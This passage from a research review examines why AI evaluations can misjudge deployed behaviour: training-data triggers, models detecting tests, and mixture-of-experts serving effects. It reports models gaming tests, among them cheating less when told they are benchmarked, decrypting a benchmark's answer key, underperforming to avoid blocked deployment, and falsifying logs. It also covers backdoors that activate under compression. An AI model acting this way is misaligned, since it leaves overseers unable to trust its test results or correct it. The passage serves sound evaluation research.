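In all these experiments, researchers deliberately included bad behaviour in the training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that ordinary training data can create triggers too. Developers assemble this data from many separate datasets, and a model can learn to associate a dataset's incidental features with the behaviour that dataset teaches.

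Tülu 3, a dense open model with public training data, sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had been trained on about 250 examples, under 0.03% of the data, that reject false claims about inventions, such as James Watt inventing the airplane, and it had learned to reject true claims in the same format too. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, or with more examples of true claims, the error became less common, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

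A benchmark's format can also act as a trigger. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of a training dataset that called for short answers, but the rewritten questions didn't ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, a model from another family, changed little. Testing Tülu 3 only on the rewritten questions would have underestimated its reasoning, so a trigger can make a model look worse in testing than it is in use.

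An automated search found similar failures in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, said that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The search kept the prompts that produced the worst failures, so its results don't measure how often users encounter them. Most of the failures are more embarrassing than dangerous, but they show that a model can acquire a trigger without an attacker or deliberately harmful data.

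### Whether separate modules make a difference

One could argue that experts add nothing new, since a dense model can hide the same behaviour. The evidence from Gaperon and Tülu 3 supports this, as does an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. They gave DeepSeek-V3.1, an MoE model, and Qwen3-32B, a dense model, similar training on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that presented the false answers as a game. When the test used the same prompt, 18.4% of DeepSeek's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 16.1% of Qwen's.

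Those models had learned from each other's false answers. When each learned from its own, the rate fell to 2.1% in DeepSeek but only to 15.1% in Qwen. The experts may not be the reason for DeepSeek's improvement, because the models differ in size and earlier training as well as in architecture. The comparison shows only that both kinds of model can acquire a trigger of about the same strength.

Another reply is that modules make hidden behaviour easier both to create and to find. The OLMoE experiment doesn't show that they make it easier to create. Adapting the routers changes only a small part of the model, but Dubiński and colleagues also trained only a small adapter to give the dense Qwen3-32B its trigger. Nobody has measured whether one method needs less data or training than the other. Adapting the routers is still an additional way to introduce a trigger, and it leaves every expert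 unchanged.

There is better evidence that modules make a trigger easier to locate. Researchers traced most of the trigger's effect in OLMoE to one expert, whereas in Gaperon about ten attention heads together accounted for only 20% to 25% of the trigger's early stage. Disrupting the trigger's path through Gaperon stopped the switch to French but also damaged the model's other abilities. However, one modular model and one non-modular model are too few to generalise from, and their triggers produced different behaviours.

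*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well single neurons in 12 models could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that ran a smaller share of their experts on each token. OLMoE beat a dense model from the same family, although the dense model used seven times as many parameters per token. If neurons have clearer roles, researchers should find it easier to identify the ones that respond to a trigger.

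The comparison somewhat favours MoE models because Herbst and colleagues chose the best result from every expert in every layer, which gives an MoE model many more chances to produce a good one. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. Their view that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical text, is hard to reconcile with the evidence that one OLMoE expert can be used for many unrelated subjects.

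Searching dense models may also be feasible. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their connection with misalignment in several models, each trained on a different narrow set of harmful examples. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. Researchers who have found the relevant heads in one model may therefore know where to look in the next, even without a router to inspect.

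Locating the responsible part also comes after discovering that something is wrong. The researchers found the expert in OLMoE by examining inputs that contained the trigger, which they already knew. An evaluator who masked each expert in turn on inputs without the trigger wouldn't see the target behaviour disappear, because it would never have appeared. A router's record can help explain a failure once a test has produced one, but the test suite must first include the trigger, which is more likely if the suite has broad coverage.

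## Whether models detect evaluation and change their behaviour

Evaluators can vary the topics, languages and formats in a test suite, but every prompt in it is still part of a test. If a model can tell tests from real use, a prompt's resemblance to a test can trigger different behaviour, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't remove that trigger.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test, even if it doesn't say so or act on it. *Evaluation invariance* means behaving the same whether or not the situation looks like a test. A model with both would pose no special problem, because recognising a test would not change its behaviour.

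Suppose an AI agent is clearing space on a company's server and finds a large folder marked "do not delete". The agent could internally represent the situation as a test without this affecting anything it writes. It could write in its reasoning that the folder looks like a test. It could leave the folder alone because it suspects a test, when it would otherwise have deleted it. Or it could wrongly guess that the test measures how much space it frees, and delete the folder to score well. Researchers measure these possibilities in different ways, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

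### Signals inside the model

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, all of them dense. They used a *probe*, a simple formula that reads one property from a model's internal numbers, and built it from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair set the same task, but one has a framing such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other a framing such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Write a(x) for the list of numbers that a given layer produces at the last token of prompt x. The probe's direction v is the average difference within the pairs, and its score for a new prompt is how far a(x) points in that direction:

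$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right), \qquad s(x) = \frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A high score means that the internal state resembles the one produced by the real-user framing.

Heidari and colleagues then scored prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benchmark prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. Other layers did much worse, and several in the Olmo models fell below 0.5.

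It is less clear what the probe detects. MASK prompts are tests, but they also differ from real conversations in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that the probe is unlikely to rely on those differences, because the prompts within each of the 16 pairs used to build it match in all three. That is reasonable, but a direction built from phrases like "AI evaluator" might also capture something like formality, which benchmark prompts could share.

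The models rarely mentioned tests. Heidari and colleagues sampled three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate the test awareness in each reply from 0 (none) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of every model's replies scored 0, and no more than 0.2% scored 2 or 3. These ratings may somewhat understate awareness, because the researchers limited replies to 1,024 tokens and instructed GPT-5.4 to choose the lower rating when in doubt.

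The probe also predicted poorly which replies would mention a test. The absolute rank correlation between its scores and the ratings stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer. A low correlation was almost inevitable, though, because nearly all the ratings were zero. If 5% of ratings are above zero, even a probe that ranked all of those replies ahead of the rest would reach a correlation of only √(3 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 0.38. The comparison with random directions is better evidence that the scores and ratings were only weakly related, because random directions reached a higher peak correlation than the probe in four of the six models.

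Heidari and colleagues next tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's internal state while it writes. Steering towards the test side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and many empty replies. The signal can therefore cause a model to talk about tests, but strengthening many other concepts inside a model also makes the model write about those concepts. The researchers did not measure whether the steered models behaved more safely.

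The two Olmo models have public checkpoints from several stages of training, and the probe could already separate the prompts before the models had any instruction training. That isn't surprising, since web text contains many benchmark questions and discussions of them. The first stage of instruction training made the separation clearer and raised the share of replies rated above zero from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger.

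### Recognising tests on request

A simpler method is to ask the models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each closed family did best.

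Some of this apparent ability reflects which model wrote the transcripts. In a separate experiment, six models judged real-use transcripts written by each of the six. None of the transcripts came from a test, so the writer should have made no difference, but it explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A benchmark that takes most of its real-use transcripts from one family of models can therefore make a model look better or worse at spotting tests than it is. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this bias.

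Models recognise some tests much more easily than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that one model labelled standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time, but mislabelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The rate was similarly low for deployment simulation, a method from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that gives a new model the openings of real conversations.

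A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and most of the models almost never mentioned a test. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed system prompt instructions to reflect on their own thinking. The rate of stated awareness therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

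### Acting on the recognition

In 2025 Hua and colleagues, whose prompt pairs Heidari and colleagues reused, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This is a possible remedy for evaluators with access to a model's internals. But Hua and colleagues had trained the model to behave differently in tests, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

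Claude Opus 4.6, a released model, detected an evaluation and changed its behaviour, though nobody had deliberately trained it to do so. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of finding obscure information on the web, in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Ordinary research questions don't come with an encrypted answer key, so these successes don't show how well the model would answer them.

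Evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they know they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and that adding it made such behaviour less common. If that holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are. But Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Kaplan also looked for an effect in experiments on models given harmful extra training, and found that the most test-like questions did not reveal a smaller change in behaviour than the others.

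These findings are compatible if the effect differs between models and tests. A 2026 study by Nayan and colleagues, which Kaplan also summarises, found that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control the response vary independently. An average over many models could therefore hide a large effect in one model.

Claude Fable 5.2 may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran it in a *honeypot*, an artificial task that offers an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

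peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment and one added line. The 34% figure may also be too low as an estimate of cheating in real use, because a honeypot can look like a test without any announcement. Across peralice's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, which would normally suggest a more honest model. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. An evaluator who used only honeypots could easily overestimate the improvement.

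### Guessing what the test measures

A model that recognises a test still has to infer which behaviour will score well. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how a situation is graded or overseen, beyond what the task describes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can correctly conclude that its alignment is being tested, then wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

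In a study of OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training that came before any safety training, the share of responses that mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. The training included no alignment tasks. The model's behaviour did not improve correspondingly. In one test, the model is invited to falsify the copy of its survey answers that it gives to a safety board. Its reasoning about oversight in this test became more common during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

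Later training increased both metagaming and misbehaviour on one test and reduced both on another. In the first test, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. Between the end of the early stage and the released model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of responses and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the second test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight in the second test or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

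What a model thinks is being tested seems to affect its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of safety prompts by what the model took the test to be about. When the model reasoned that a prompt was testing instruction-following, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the prompt was testing boundaries. A single measure of awareness would combine these two groups and could show almost no effect. However, the prompts that suggest a test of instruction-following may also be less alarming, which would account for part of the difference.

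*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often each of six models made the right decision in safety evaluations and in production situations that called for a comparable decision. The decisions came from long agent tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to choose what to do. All six models did worse in evaluation than in production, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

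A model that behaves well only under observation would show the opposite pattern. The comparison alone can't establish the cause, because the test situations might have been harder or less clear than the real ones. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and stating an incorrect one substantially lowered it.

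The experiment is good evidence that information about the objective changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models' own guesses caused the original gap. Telling an agent that a test measures whether it respects restrictions is close to instructing it to respect them, and the agent might follow that hint even if it had never made a guess of its own.

The Fable 5.2 result may be consistent with the finding that a mere announcement has no effect, although the two seem to conflict. As well as announcing a test, the line that peralice added said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour". This strongly suggests that cheating would count against the model, so the line was closer to stating an objective than to announcing a test. One could check this by replacing it with a line of similar length that announces a speed benchmark. If Fable 5.2 then cheated in about a third of runs again,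 the stated objective would be the likely cause of the earlier drop in cheating.

### Anthropic's 43% figure

Anthropic has published a measure of how often its models recognise an evaluation and act on that recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with access to the model's internal signals reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the signals connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

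The 43% counts tests in which the model's awareness of being tested shaped its choice. The model may have recognised more tests than that, since weaker scores also cover recognition that didn't affect what it did. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model behaved better than it would have in real use, because a choice shaped by awareness could be a refusal, a remark that the situation looks artificial, or a harmful action taken because nothing real seems to be at stake. It depends on a judge's reading of internal signals, and it describes audit scenarios rather than ordinary conversations.

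cheema makes two main criticisms. The wording of the system card is confusing and the results incomplete, so it is hard to tell how common awareness was in the audits. Anthropic also offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The second is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the audits to predict deployment. An audit that finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts could be an underestimate, an overestimate or about right, and the 43% doesn't help to decide which.

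Researchers can measure how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal signal of that awareness and rerunning the same audits. Li and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic system cards that report similar tests, in which safety-relevant behaviour changed. The comparison needs a control, because any disturbance to a model's internal state can change its behaviour. Evaluation awareness already affects how outsiders assess models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs too often stated that it was in a test.

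Even if a model is evaluation invariant, a test can be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that mistakes a test for real use but still acts differently after release, because its job is different. For example, a test might have the model design a company's security systems from scratch, when its actual role is to work as one part of an existing system.

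### How a test signal could reach the router

A router works much like a probe. A probe multiplies a layer's internal numbers by a direction researchers chose, while a router multiplies nearly the same numbers, usually after rescaling, by directions it learned in training. If those numbers contain signs of a test, the router may respond to them.

Write w_i for the row of the router's matrix that gives expert i its score, and suppose that a test-like setting changes a token's internal state from x to x + d. Expert i is the last expert to make the cut and expert j the first to miss it. They swap places if

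$$(w_j - w_i)\cdot d \;>\; (w_i - w_j)\cdot x$$

The left-hand side is the *relative shift*, which is how much more the test-like setting helps j than i. The right-hand side is the gap between their scores in the real-use setting.

Suppose a layer runs the two highest-scoring experts for each token, and in a customer's conversation expert A scores 3.0, B scores 2.0 and C scores 1.8. A and B run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. A test-like setting then lowers B's score by 0.1 and raises C's by 0.2. This relative shift of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 gap between B and C, so C overtakes B by 2.0 to 1.9 and runs in its place, with a weight of about 0.27. If the relative shift had been 0.15, A and B would still have run, with only a slight change in their weights.

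The example assumes that the signal affects the router's scores. A probe can use any direction in x, but the signal might lie mostly in what Ye and colleagues call the blind part, which has no effect on those scores. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, up to an eighth of the dimensions affect the scores. A random direction would have about 35% of its length (√(1/8)) in those dimensions, so a strong signal would probably have some effect. But the directions that carry meaning aren't random, and in the middle layers a sign of a test could affect the routers as little as Ye and colleagues found that language and word identity do.

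Mixture-of-experts models can recognise tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, had an AUROC of 0.76 on EvalDetectBench. Its answers show that the model has information about whether it is looking at a test when asked, but not that its routers use this information or that the information is present while the model works on an ordinary task.

Even if routers respond to test-like settings, the effect on behaviour could be small. In a layer with hundreds of experts, the scores near the cut-off tend to be close, so a small shift can easily swap two experts, but the expert that drops out usually has one of the smallest weights. Across many layers, such swaps could change the routing of most tokens while the output might barely change. For example, if a test-like setting had an independent 5% chance of changing a token's selection in each of 40 layers, the chance of at least one change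 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

A test signal in the blind part of x can also change an expert's output without changing the routing, and attention steps can carry the signal too. Evaluation awareness could therefore cause a within-module shift as well as a usage shift.

### An experiment with matched prompts

Researchers could check whether routers respond to a test by running the matched comparison from the section on routing, which gives an open MoE model the same requests in benchmark-like and customer-like settings.

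Suitable requests would be a few hundred agent tasks that offer a tempting shortcut, each written in matched benchmark and customer settings. Each task would also need a control pair that differs by just as many words but in a way unrelated to testing, such as a change in the customer's industry. The control is essential because almost any change in wording will alter some expert paths. If routing differs clearly more between the benchmark and customer settings than within the control pair, that would be evidence that the model is responding to the test.

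The researchers should compare routing only on tokens that both versions share, because the model's replies will diverge once it starts to write, and differences in the text will affect the routing. One solution is to feed the same prewritten reply through the model under both settings. Saving the routers' scores as well as their choices would also help, because the scores would reveal a shift that was too small to change the selection on these prompts but might change it on others.

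A difference in routing would not show that routing causes the change in behaviour. Researchers could test whether it does by running the test-like prompts with the expert choices recorded from the customer-like ones, much as Liang and colleagues imposed the original routing on retrained models. Suppose the model cheats in 30% of runs in the customer setting and 10% in the test setting, and imposing the customer routing on the shared tokens raises the test figure to 16%. That would close 6 points of the 20-point gap, or 30%. Imposing routing from an unrelated prompt would show how much of the rise comes from disturbing the routing at all.

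Researchers could use steering as a second check. They would find the direction that separates the two settings in a given layer, split it into its visible and blind parts, and add each part separately just before the router. Adding the blind part doesn't change that router's scores, so any immediate effect must come from the experts that were already running. Router scores in later layers could still change, because those experts would pass on different outputs. To isolate effects that don't depend on routing, the researchers would also have to hold the expert choices and weights fixed in the later layers.

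## How serving conditions change which modules run

A system may run different modules in testing and in use even if the model detects nothing about its situation. Operators serve large models to many people at once, on several kinds of hardware and often in compressed form, all of which can change which modules a router selects. Products that combine several models can also send the same request to different models.

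### Requests that share a batch

A server saves time by processing many requests together in a *batch*, usually generating one token for each request at every step. In some systems, which experts process a token depends on what else is in the batch.

One cause is a *capacity limit*, which caps the number of tokens that an expert accepts. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) sets the limit for its image models at

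$$B = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{k\,T\,C}{E}\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, k the number of experts per token, E the number of experts and C a factor that adds slack. Suppose that 12 tokens share a layer of four experts, with k = 1 and C = 1, so that each expert accepts three tokens. A token whose router picks expert 2 gets that expert if no more than two earlier tokens in the batch have taken it. If three have, expert 2 doesn't process the token. The same prompt can therefore get different treatment depending on other people's requests. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that setting C above 1 leaves room for uneven demand.

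Newer methods deliberately make routing depend on the batch, because loading experts from memory takes up much of the serving time. In Qwen3, each token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, but 16 tokens together need about 82 on average if the router spreads them evenly. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 64 can need 95% of a layer's experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each token only its top few experts, then fills its remaining places with experts that the server is already loading for other tokens. *BASE* (2026) instead caps the number of experts the server loads for the whole batch.

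With three guaranteed experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 80.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 80.4% under normal routing. With only those three experts and no borrowing, it scored 51.2%. A request running alone on the server can't borrow experts from other requests, so an evaluator who sent one request at a time would test the model without borrowing, unless the operator turned the method off for small batches. The larger Qwen3-235B fell from 68.5% to 63.4% on a coding benchmark with three guaranteed experts.

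### Rounding errors and close scores

Even when the routing rule doesn't depend on the batch, the batch may still affect the arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total.

Suppose that a layer runs the two highest-scoring experts and rounds each result to three significant figures. Expert 1 scores 2.00 and expert 4 scores 1.01. Expert 5's score is the sum 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004. If the processor starts with the large term, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so experts 1 and 4 run. If it adds the small terms first, they make 0.016, and the total rounds to 1.02, so experts 1 and 5 run.

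Expert 1 has a weight of about 0.73 and the other expert about 0.27, whether the other is expert 4 or expert 5. For one number in the layer's output, experts 1, 4 and 5 might produce 1, 2 and −2. The layer then gives 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 1.27 with expert 4, but 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 2 = 0.19 with expert 5. A rounding difference of 0.02 in one score has changed the output by 1.08, and later routers receive the changed result. If expert 5 had produced 1.9, the output would have been 1.24, almost the same as with expert 4.

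Real hardware rounds more finely than this, but real scores can be very close. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured the score gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was between 0.047 and 0.078, depending on the model and the text.

The order of addition can depend on how many other people are using the server, because that affects the batch size, and serving software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The AI company Thinking Machines explained this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. It asked Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's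 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

That experiment didn't record which experts ran, and dense models can vary in the same way. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the experts used in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, a serving program, then ran the same text through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If these differences were independent across the model's 48 layers, a 10% rate would affect over 99% of tokens, so they cluster somewhat on particular tokens.

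The two programs' next-token probabilities also differed more than twice as much as they did for a dense model, measured by KL divergence (0.0015 against 0.0006). When the training program reused the serving program's choice of experts, the divergence fell to 0.00075, which is good evidence that routing caused most of the extra difference. Developers now use this technique, called *routing replay*, in reinforcement learning, and *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to MoE models for keeping that training stable. The 10% rate probably overstates the mismatch between two runs on the same server, but a developer who evaluates a model in one program and deploys it in another could see a similar rate.

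Rounding flips probably go in both directions about equally often, in which case they make individual answers hard to reproduce without creating much of a usage shift overall. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, use a score that separates these two effects. Write u and u′ for the routing signatures of two runs of the same response. Averaged over L layers, the drift is

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{e} \lvert u_{\ell,e} - u'_{\ell,e} \rvert$$

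If one token moves from expert 2 to expert 5 and another moves from 5 to 2, D stays at zero even though both tokens take new paths. An evaluator who compares only the totals would miss such swaps. Checking the answers might not reveal them either, since two experts with the same output for a token give identical probabilities, as Jin and colleagues point out.

Operators can remove the effect of batch size on the arithmetic. In 50 trials of one test, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) found up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The original fix slowed a job on a small model from 26 seconds to 42, but *Detent* (2026) reports nearly normal speed. DeepSeek built its own version for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), partly to keep training and serving consistent. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without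 Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), evaluators who want identical outputs must also match the hardware, the software, the compression format and the number of processors that share each calculation. These measures don't help if the routing rule takes the batch into account, as in the method of Oncescu and colleagues.

### Compressed models

Compression has a more consistent effect than rounding because it changes the same weights for every request. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the memory they need to about a quarter. In an example from *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026), this lets an MoE model with 30 billion parameters fit on one 80-gigabyte processor instead of two. A developer may test the full version while other companies deploy compressed copies.

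Felicio compressed OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B but left the router weights unchanged, so any change in routing came from changes in the routers' inputs. At 4 bits, the set of chosen experts changed for 40% to 57% of token-layer pairs.

To see how much this mattered, Felicio ran each compressed model again with the original model's router scores and counted how many next-token choices still changed. Routing accounted for only 7% to 15% of the changed tokens at 4 bits. At 8 bits, where compression disturbs the model much less, it accounted for 48% to 66%, though exact ties between scores may explain part of that. So 4-bit compression greatly changes which experts run, but most of its effect on the output comes from changes in what the model's parts compute. *EAC-MoE* (2025) suggests one reason the changed routing does little harm. Even under harsher 2-bit compression, 95.9% of the displaced experts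 still ranked in the top 16, so many had only narrowly missed selection.

### Effects on refusals

A changed token matters for safety only if it changes which requests the model complies with, and there is much less evidence about that. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts in different batches. It found no overall effect, though the test could only detect changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more. A few answers switched between safe and unsafe, more often to unsafe. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the test could miss a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 3% of harmful requests.

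Running fewer experts to save time appears to be riskier. *SafeStart* (2026) finds that this practice makes models less safe. Its main test keeps about two-thirds of the experts that each token would normally use. The paper proposes a correction inside the serving software that aims to restore the original model's refusals. Operators who reduce the number of experts this way do not intend to affect safety, unlike the researchers who suppressed experts because of their link to refusal.

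*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the KV cache, the store of numbers that attention keeps for earlier tokens, and gave the models 320 harmful requests. The table shows the results at 4 bits.

| Model | Type | Refusals, uncompressed | Refusals, 4-bit cache | Original refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | MoE | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |
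| DeepSeek-7B | Dense | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dense | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |

Mixtral's overall refusal rate hardly changed, but the model stopped refusing 19 of the 120 requests it had originally refused and began refusing 22 others. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would miss this effect of compression. At 2 bits the damage was obvious, since Mixtral complied with nearly 96% of the requests it had previously refused. Compression can therefore change safety behaviour, but these figures don't show that the routers were responsible, because the dense Mistral-7B, which has no routers, lost a larger share of its refusals at 4 bits.

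According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), audits have found that refusals rise in some models and fall in others after their weights are compressed, depending partly on the method. The paper also cites work in which an attacker prepares a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone compresses it. Compression then works like a trigger, so no prompt could reveal the bad behaviour in a test of the full-precision model.

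### Products that choose between models

OpenAI's GPT-5 is an early and well-documented example of a product that switches between whole models. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought it was a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company continuously trained the router on signals from real use, such as when people switched models by hand. Smaller "mini" models took over once a user reached a usage limit. The same question could therefore reach a different model in October than in August, or after the user reached the limit.

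In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router as well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025) that the router might move individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model. That December, the news site Storyboard18 reported that OpenAI had removed automatic switching, including this safeguard. OpenAI said the default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, had improved enough to handle these conversations.

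ChatGPT users now make more of the choices themselves. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a slider that lets paying users decide how much the model thinks, and a "Think" button for free users. Other choices are still automatic. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT Voice has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions since September 2026. Business customers with flexible pricing can set the "Auto" mode to send reasoning tasks to a smaller model, according to OpenAI's help pages. Anthropic's products still switch to another model when a safety classifier flags a request.

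Developers usually test models through an *API*, an interface that lets their software call a model by name. This bypasses the product's router. Willison notes that GPT-5.1 Auto, the routed version of GPT-5.1, wasn't available through the API.

Suppose a product sends 70% of messages to a fast model that fails 2% of the time, 20% to a reasoning model that fails 0.5% of the time, and 10% to a mini model that fails 6% of the time. The product fails 2.1% of the time, about four times as often as the reasoning model alone. Testing each model on the same questions might not predict the 2.1%, because the router gives the reasoning model harder questions. Testing a single model can also make a product look less safe than it is, for example when the product moves messages about self-harm to a more careful model but the test sends them to the default model.

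A model may also have to continue a conversation that another model started. OpenAI warns that old ChatGPT conversations now run on newer models, so the answers may differ when someone resumes them.

### Faults that evaluations missed

Requests can also go to the wrong servers by accident. In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's account, describes how a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

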